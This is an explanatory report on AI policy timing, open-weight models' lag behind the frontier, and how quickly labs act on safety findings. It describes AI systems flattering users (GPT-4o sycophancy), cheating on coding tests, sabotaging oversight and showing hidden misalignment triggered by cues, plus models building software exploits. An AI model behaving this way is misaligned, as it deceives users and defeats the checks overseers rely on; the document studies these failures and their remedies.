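Even a legislature that could act very quickly would have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult. While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

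AI has already moved some way from the first situation toward the second. In 2022, a strict rule on large language models would have affected a few laboratories that earned little from them. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy in future years. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the big technology companies "sneeze", the rest of the market "would catch pneumonia". A government that severely restricted AI now would have to consider the effects on pensions and banks as well as on software companies.

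Political support for controlling AI can fall even as governments learn more about the risks. Governments knew more in 2024 than in 2023, but those in the United States did less. Public attention had faded and opponents had organised, though the AI agent incidents of 2026 later revived interest in the subject. A government that waits for better evidence may lose the votes it needs to act on it.

### The case for waiting

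The AI Act's first draft is the best argument against early rules. The Commission started before most governments and consulted widely, but still focused on the wrong systems. If the draft had become law in 2022, the EU would have had detailed rules for software that sorts job applications and almost none for the developers of GPT-4.

Early rules can also rely on a poor measure. The US order and the AI Act both used training computation to identify dangerous models, because it is easy to count before a model is tested. It becomes less reliable as training methods improve. DeepMind's correction of the scaling laws cut the computation needed to match GPT-3 by about a factor of three, so a threshold written before it would have missed models it was meant to cover. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 California bill, he raised a related objection that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous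 as the large ones it covered.

A badly designed proposal may make later ones harder to pass. Berger believes the original version of the California bill mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents of AI safety regulation. Even funders who worried about AI were once unsure what to ask for. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by moving development to countries with lower standards.

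Tuna counters that early rules can protect a technology as well as the public. In her view, accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and more thoughtful rules beforehand could have prevented those accidents and left more room for innovation. Her comparison with AI depends on regulators knowing in advance which accidents to prevent. They had a better chance of knowing this for reactors, whose physics engineers understood, than they have for AI models, whose abilities surprise their developers.

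The AI Act's history also supports starting early, even though the draft had faults. Because a bill was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers could add general-purpose models to it within a year. The United States had no such bill and still has no federal statute on frontier developers. A poor draft is useful if lawmakers can correct it before it becomes law, or easily afterwards. For example, the Commission can change the Act's computation threshold without a new law. China's regulators called their measures "interim", a sign that they expect to revise them.

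Collingridge similarly thought that, since nobody can foresee a technology's effects well, governments should prefer decisions they can easily reverse and keep looking for mistakes. For AI, this favours duties to report and test, which can begin before anyone knows the exact danger, and if-then commitments, which impose stricter measures only once a stated capability appears. California chose duties of the first kind in SB 53. Their weakness is that officials can learn of a danger from a report without having any power to stop it.

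## 2024 to 2026: how fast rivals match a new capability

Developers respond to one another's advances much faster than lawmakers do. DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3, and Meta took 23 to replicate it. By 2026, closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, were overtaking one another every few weeks, and the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind. These figures suggest that copying has become faster, but the evidence is mixed.

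### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which, unlike older language models, wrote out a long chain of working before it answered, so it could test ideas, find mistakes and try again. Developers now call such systems reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its capabilities index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

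Developers train reasoning models by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. They give an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the reasoning in the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large influence.

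OpenAI said o1-preview's gains came from reinforcement learning and grew with more training and more time to think. It did not release the algorithm, the training problems or the model's unedited reasoning. DeepSeek therefore knew which direction to take, but had to work out which rewards to use and how to make the training work on a very large model. It had a head start because it had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it released its own reasoning model, R1, with the trained parameters and a paper describing the method.

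Other developers followed at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's release dates, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview came out on 28 November 2024, 11 weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 took 19 weeks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost 24. None of the three overtook OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, more than six months after o1-preview.

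Using the new method was easier than matching OpenAI's results. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the models on tests that were popular at the time. On a scale where the best model of the period scores 100, R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. DeepSeek closed that gap with a revised R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview was released.

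Even these dates may be misleading. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a second-hand report that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If true, Anthropic spent most of the five months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release turning a working method into a product. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the lag between the two companies' research remains unknown.

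R1 also changed what other companies released. Several Chinese laboratories followed DeepSeek in publishing their models' parameters. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI has measured the open-weight gap on the ECI in two ways. For its October 2025 estimate, it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time and measured the time between the two lines at each score both had reached. The gap since January 2023 averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounds this average to 3 in its headline. The gap sometimes vanished. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.

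Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as significantly better. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that looks weaker 19 times out of 20 still counts as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

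Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up under the stricter rule, but the generous rule could count the two models as level.

Six months is probably the better estimate. At 14 points a year, the frontier needs about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch also gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so Epoch may have no results from which to score them.

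Epoch's estimate of the gap rose from three months to four, but this is not good evidence that the gap is widening. Epoch used a different procedure each time, and four months is well within the confidence interval of the first estimate.

Among all models, leads have been short since GPT-4, which held the top ECI score for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, by o1, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

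Rivals may need more than these seven weeks to match a new model, because a developer often replaces its own leader, as OpenAI did when o1 followed o1-mini. Releases have also become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the period before. Seven weeks is 49 days, close to the 51-day interval, so the time at the top may largely reflect how often the leading companies release models.

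### The gap in hacking skills

The ECI combines many skills, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a group of simulated computer networks that a model had to break into alone. One requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this second test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5,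 released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks. A model may also get stuck because it can't keep to a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also says the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) made in April 2026.

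Other measurements from 2026 fall in a similar range. The Decoder reports one by Lyptus Research, which compared models on hacking tasks by how long the tasks take people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two more, one based on a hacking version of the ECI and the other on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, January to May 2026 | best available each day | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
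| AISI short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 |
| Lyptus Research hacking tasks | open models as a group | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI furniture assembly, September 2026 | open models as a group | about 7 |
| Epoch AI hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

GLM-5.3 was newer than the model AISI tested, yet Epoch's estimate for it is at the top of AISI's range. The tests differ too much to prove that the gap has grown again, but they don't show that it is still narrowing.

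A model can be dangerous without matching the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. It succeeded for six Firefox releases. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how they use it. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

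### Three ways to catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how laboratories could stay close to the frontier with a tenth of its computing. They can innovate themselves, copy others' innovations, or train on the outputs of a rival's model.

Laboratories with little computing could pass the frontier only by inventing new methods. A shortage of computing can encourage invention, as it costs less to gamble and fail on a small training run than on a huge one, and DeepSeek has had successes such as GRPO. But finding new methods requires many experiments, which use most of AI companies' computing. Some innovations also save more at larger scales. Talent is expensive too. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.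 Epoch thinks that laboratories with little computing will probably innovate more slowly than the leaders.

Copying a method avoids much of the work of discovering it, even when few details are public. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months while knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold used about half as much computation but was less accurate, scoring 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

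A laboratory that copies still has to work out the missing details and do its own training. Epoch estimates that even a laboratory that knew a rival's method perfectly on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, while the rival moved further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't made experiments unnecessary. The leaders can also copy from the laboratories behind them, especially those that publish their models.

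The third way, loosely called distillation in the industry, is to train on a stronger model's answers. It requires access to the stronger model but little data. Researchers can transfer much of R1's ability to a smaller model with about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It says MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged roughly 10,000 tokens, that would be at least 100 billion tokens.

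Distillation becomes less effective as the student model gets smaller. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62.1 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. A laboratory that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of task probably has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

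Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the frontier with several times less computing, but not ten times less. It concludes that the three methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It thinks the capability gap has stayed fairly constant because the computing gap hasn't changed much either. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

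Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains Z.ai's results more simply, by saying that the company is very good at its work. Its first GLM model dates from March 2021, and few developers have worked on one line of models for longer. This explanation is compatible with Epoch's account, because a laboratory's skill also determines how much it can learn from what others publish. DeepSeek's R1, for example, combined an algorithm the company already had with a direction that OpenAI had shown to be worth pursuing.

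### Is copying getting faster?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in March 2023. The revised R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period, defined by models that carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to surpass Claude Opus 4.5. On these figures, the time roughly halves with each period.

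There are only three cases, and the lag in the last depends on which closed model it is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to surpass GPT-5.2. If the third case is measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell by less than a third instead of by half.

The earliest figures may also exaggerate the improvement. TIME reported Epoch AI's estimate from November 2024 that open models were about a year behind, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that they took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of difficult coding tasks. Yet Epoch's later average for January 2023 to October 2025, which covers most of the same period, is only 3.5 months. The later analysis also found a lag of about 14 months for GPT-4, but its average includes many other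 levels of capability that open models reached sooner. Much of the apparent acceleration between the 2024 figure and the later average therefore comes from the change in method.

Different indexes also show different trends. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the ECI, the gap vanished in the summer of 2024 and then reappeared. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that the gap narrowed over two years to between 4 and 8 months. The lag is probably shorter than it was for GPT-4, but these measurements don't show a steady decline.

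How far behind a model appears can depend on which tests are used. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a week-old OpenAI model, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the list included no hard mathematics or hacking. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to computer tasks and coding, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. It also did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

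Hacking tests showed a similar split. In a joint British and American government evaluation that The Decoder describes, Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. A month later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, however, GLM-5.3 trailed both at turning such flaws into working attacks. Developers can tune a model for a well-known benchmark, so matching one score is easier than matching a model's general ability. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although their tests put Kimi K3 ahead of it.

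### What secrecy hides

Companies still hold models back, as OpenAI and DeepMind did with GPT-3 and Gopher. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and released the related Fable 5 on 9 June. An outsider who measures rivals' response time from Fable 5's release therefore starts counting 15 weeks late. If open-weight developers released their models as soon as they were ready, adding those 15 weeks would nearly double a measured gap of four months.

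The delay between the end of training and release is not new, and it doesn't seem to be growing. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They estimate a wait of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February. Secrecy may therefore make every measured gap too short, but it may not explain why recent gaps look shorter than older ones.

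Secrecy does little to protect a lead over a rival that is already close. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon for the model to have been a response.

Withholding a model probably hurts laboratories further behind the most, because they can't train on its outputs. Releasing a model but hiding its method seems to protect a lead less. DeepSeek followed o1-preview within five months, and as with GPT-3, knowing that the approach worked probably mattered more than knowing the details.

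All the gaps above measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is today. People preparing for the spread of a new capability need to know how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which may be longer if the leader has just made a large jump. scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and forecast that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai are steeper and gave late December 2026. These forecasts depend on an estimated ECI score for Mythos Preview, which Epoch had not rated.

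## How long safety findings take to change what laboratories do

Leading developers usually match one another's new capabilities within weeks or months, but they respond to safety findings much less predictably. OpenAI took almost five years to apply a 2017 method to its main language model, while Anthropic reportedly put a remedy for a newer problem into production within ten months of the first paper on that problem.

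### Learning from human preferences

Designers normally have to write a formula for the reward in reinforcement learning, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. If the formula is bad, a program may score well without doing what they wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this problem to concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values, and proposed replacing the formula with people's judgements.

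In their method, a person watches pairs of video clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can. If R and S are the predicted rewards added up over the two clips, the reward model puts the chance that the person prefers the first clip at

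e<sup>R</sup> ÷ (e<sup>R</sup> + e<sup>S</sup>)

The chance is 50 per cent when R and S are equal, and 88 per cent when R is larger by 2. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

For the simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the program to learn most of the skills. At three to five seconds each, they would take a person 35 to 58 minutes. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward formula. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did, so the method took little enough human time to use on large systems.

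In March 2022, 57 months later, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in this way. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people chose between the model's answers to requests that users had sent to OpenAI, and the company used their choices as the reward. ChatGPT, trained by similar methods, followed that November.

Much of the delay was probably a wait for a language model good enough to benefit from the method. Failure to notice the method was not the cause, since its inventors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The delay was 22 months if we count from GPT-3's publication in May 2020. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* says that most methods building on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not work very well with GPT-3.

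It is harder to tell whether RLHF spread because it was safer or because it made better products. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as work on alignment, which here meant making the model act as its user intends. Raters found its answers more appropriate, and it followed explicit constraints more reliably. Safety researchers and paying customers would both want these improvements.

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* against people who thought it had done more harm than good. One critic in the discussion of the post argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The opposing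 view was that RLHF hardly affected revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

The critic overstated RLHF's effect, since ChatGPT was also free and used a newer model. But the commercial explanation for the method's spread is still stronger. Another commenter pointed out that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, safety researchers influenced when the method appeared and who had it first, and other developers wanted it because it was useful in products.

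### Sycophancy

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval may learn to tell them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic researchers measured it in December 2022, and in October 2023 a team from Anthropic and elsewhere published tests that other developers could use. OpenAI also knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

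On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

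None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work had not become part of the release process. The new model did well on the standard behaviour tests, which OpenAI later decided were neither broad nor deep enough. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but such a trial can't show whether a model is too eager to please. The tests that could stop a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users.

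Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead.

OpenAI responded within days of releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems such as deception or hallucination, even when the only evidence was people's impressions, to announce minor updates along with their known limitations, and to have volunteers test some releases first. Outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps these promises.

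OpenAI took 29 months from the first measurements of sycophancy to add a test for it, and four days from the start of the release to begin withdrawing the model. Its main reward signal already discouraged sycophancy, so it had not ignored the problem for all of those 29 months. But without a test, OpenAI could not tell when a change in training had undone that effect.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in many other ways, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

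OpenAI had a detailed follow-up by June. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A model trained on real coding tasks where it could cheat became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

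The researchers then looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They found a pattern that also becomes active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. The bad training seemed to have taught the model to act like such a character.

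OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported that the misalignment was apparently easy to repair, as further training on 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score down to zero. The post also suggested that monitoring patterns in a model's internal activity could give early warning of misalignment during training, but it did not announce that OpenAI was using such a system. In 2026 OpenAI tested whether training a model on good traits might improve its behaviour more widely.

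Anthropic pursued a different remedy. Betley and colleagues had already found that the model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed a similar idea into a general technique in *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025). The team included members of Anthropic's fellows programme and staff from Anthropic and Redwood Research.

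In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples to produce the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the programming solutions in the training data cheat by working only on the visible test, developers add an instruction to write code that passes that test and fails on other inputs. The model then learns to cheat when asked, which makes it less likely to learn to cheat unasked. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

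Wichers and colleagues tried this on cheating in code, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings with little loss of useful skills. In one experiment, every training solution was a cheat, but with two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct code more often after training than before.

The technique takes almost no extra resources, but its effect can depend on small differences in wording. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than one to "respond" as if it was. The researchers suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of the five cases they tested, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it worked ranged from 0.57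 to 0.90.

By the end of 2025, within ten months of the discovery of emergent misalignment, Anthropic had used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this use, citing a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues.

Dubiński and colleagues also showed that this remedy, and others like it, can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when they asked it to format its answers as Python text, which resembled the insecure code. Another model, trained on data that included recipes for poisonous fish dishes, gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of requests about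 being bored on a fishing trip and to none about a road trip.

The repair that OpenAI had found easy had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 examples of good behaviour, models first trained on insecure code could still misbehave when a request contained hints of code. With inoculation prompting, the added instruction could trigger the bad behaviour, and so could harmless instructions of a similar form. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to Anthropic's production training. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful and note that their experiments were small and artificial.

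Anthropic adopted the remedy before researchers knew its main limitation. That was probably reasonable for a measure that took so little effort, provided that the company didn't treat good test results as proof that the problem was gone. The effect also remains easy to produce. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), published 18 months after the discovery, found misalignment rates of about 17 to 35 per cent across several models and types of bad training.

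### Sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look inside GPT-4o. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers can then work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features and found 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment.

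Sparse autoencoders spread quickly among safety researchers after two influential papers in 2023. By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling them up one of its two main goals, according to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024). Later that year, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presented a better version that the team had developed. Researchers could adopt the tool without changing any product or persuading anyone outside their own team.

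Nobody knew how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked, because there was no list of a model's true features to compare their results with. The DeepMind team therefore tried them on a practical task. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) describes how the team used them to detect requests with a harmful purpose, including requests that used tricks to get past a model's safeguards. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with tricks that the detectors had not seen.

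A linear probe, a much simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder, did better. It multiplies each of the model's raw numbers by a weight and adds the results to produce a score. It was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The sparse autoencoder seemed to discard information needed for the task.

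The team responded by deprioritizing research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues say their own results were disheartening but would not have been enough to justify this without similar findings elsewhere. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which two of the DeepMind researchers co-wrote, found that simple methods could match several of the tool's apparent successes. The first test had been fair to the tool, since the team had chosen a task on which it expected sparse autoencoders to do well.

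The team changed its priorities 11 months after naming sparse autoencoders as a main goal. The change was quick partly because the people who ran the test also decided what the team would work on. They had no product to withdraw and no other department to persuade, though they did have to admit that much of their earlier work looked less valuable.

Later work supported their decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial test in which the true features were known, and the sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up trying to understand models completely and was choosing projects it could test on practical safety tasks.

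Three months after DeepMind's post, OpenAI nevertheless used a sparse autoencoder to explain emergent misalignment. This didn't contradict DeepMind's decision, because Smith and colleagues had said that the tool could still help to investigate mysterious behaviour, and emergent misalignment was a good example. They complained that the field had invested too much in the hope of something more general.

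### What made responses fast or slow

The delays measure different things, so the intervals in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Finding | Start | Change in practice | Months | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can learn from human preferences | June 2017 | OpenAI publishes InstructGPT, March 2022 | 57 | GPT-3 made the method useful |
| Models tell users what they want to hear | December 2022 | OpenAI adds tests to its release process, May 2025 | 29 | a faulty release |
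| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | February 2025 | Anthropic uses a remedy in production, by December 2025 | up to 10 | research on a cheap remedy |
| Sparse autoencoders do poorly on practical tasks | April 2024, as a main goal | DeepMind lowers their priority, March 2025 | 11 | the team's own tests and similar results elsewhere |

Commercial benefit didn't guarantee a fast response, since the method with the greatest commercial value took the longest. But commercial benefit probably explains why RLHF became standard once it worked well. With sycophancy, commercial signals wrongly favoured the flattering model, because users in the trial liked it. When a safety measure makes users less satisfied in the short run, somebody needs the authority to block a release despite favourable figures.

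It helped when a finding was easy to apply, but that was not enough. Adding an instruction to training examples takes little work, and Anthropic did it within months. Testing for sycophancy also takes little work, and public tests had been available to OpenAI for 18 months before its faulty update. But OpenAI had no rule that someone had to run such a test and could stop the release if the model failed.

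It also helped when the same organisation developed a remedy and used it. Anthropic staff worked on inoculation prompting, and the DeepMind team tested the tool it favoured. But the original finding could come from outside. Betley and colleagues did not work at OpenAI, but its researchers reproduced and extended their result within four months. The result was striking, and a laboratory could check it with a short training run. OpenAI's own research on emotional reliance had less effect on its April 2025 release, so in-house knowledge didn't ensure that the people in charge of releases would use it.

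Among these cases, only OpenAI's sycophancy tests came after harm had occurred. After the AI agent incidents of 2026, Anthropic likewise added pre-release tests for the behaviour involved. In both cases, the incident made it obvious which test was missing. Most safety findings don't come with a public failure that shows why they matter, but the cases of human preferences and emergent misalignment show that laboratories can act without one.

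### Could AI shorten the delay?

Laboratories might respond to new safety findings much faster if AI systems could find and test remedies by themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an automated system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and other failures with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published a month later, used language models to study how people might supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

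A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August. It tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and cheating, in small open-weight models. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

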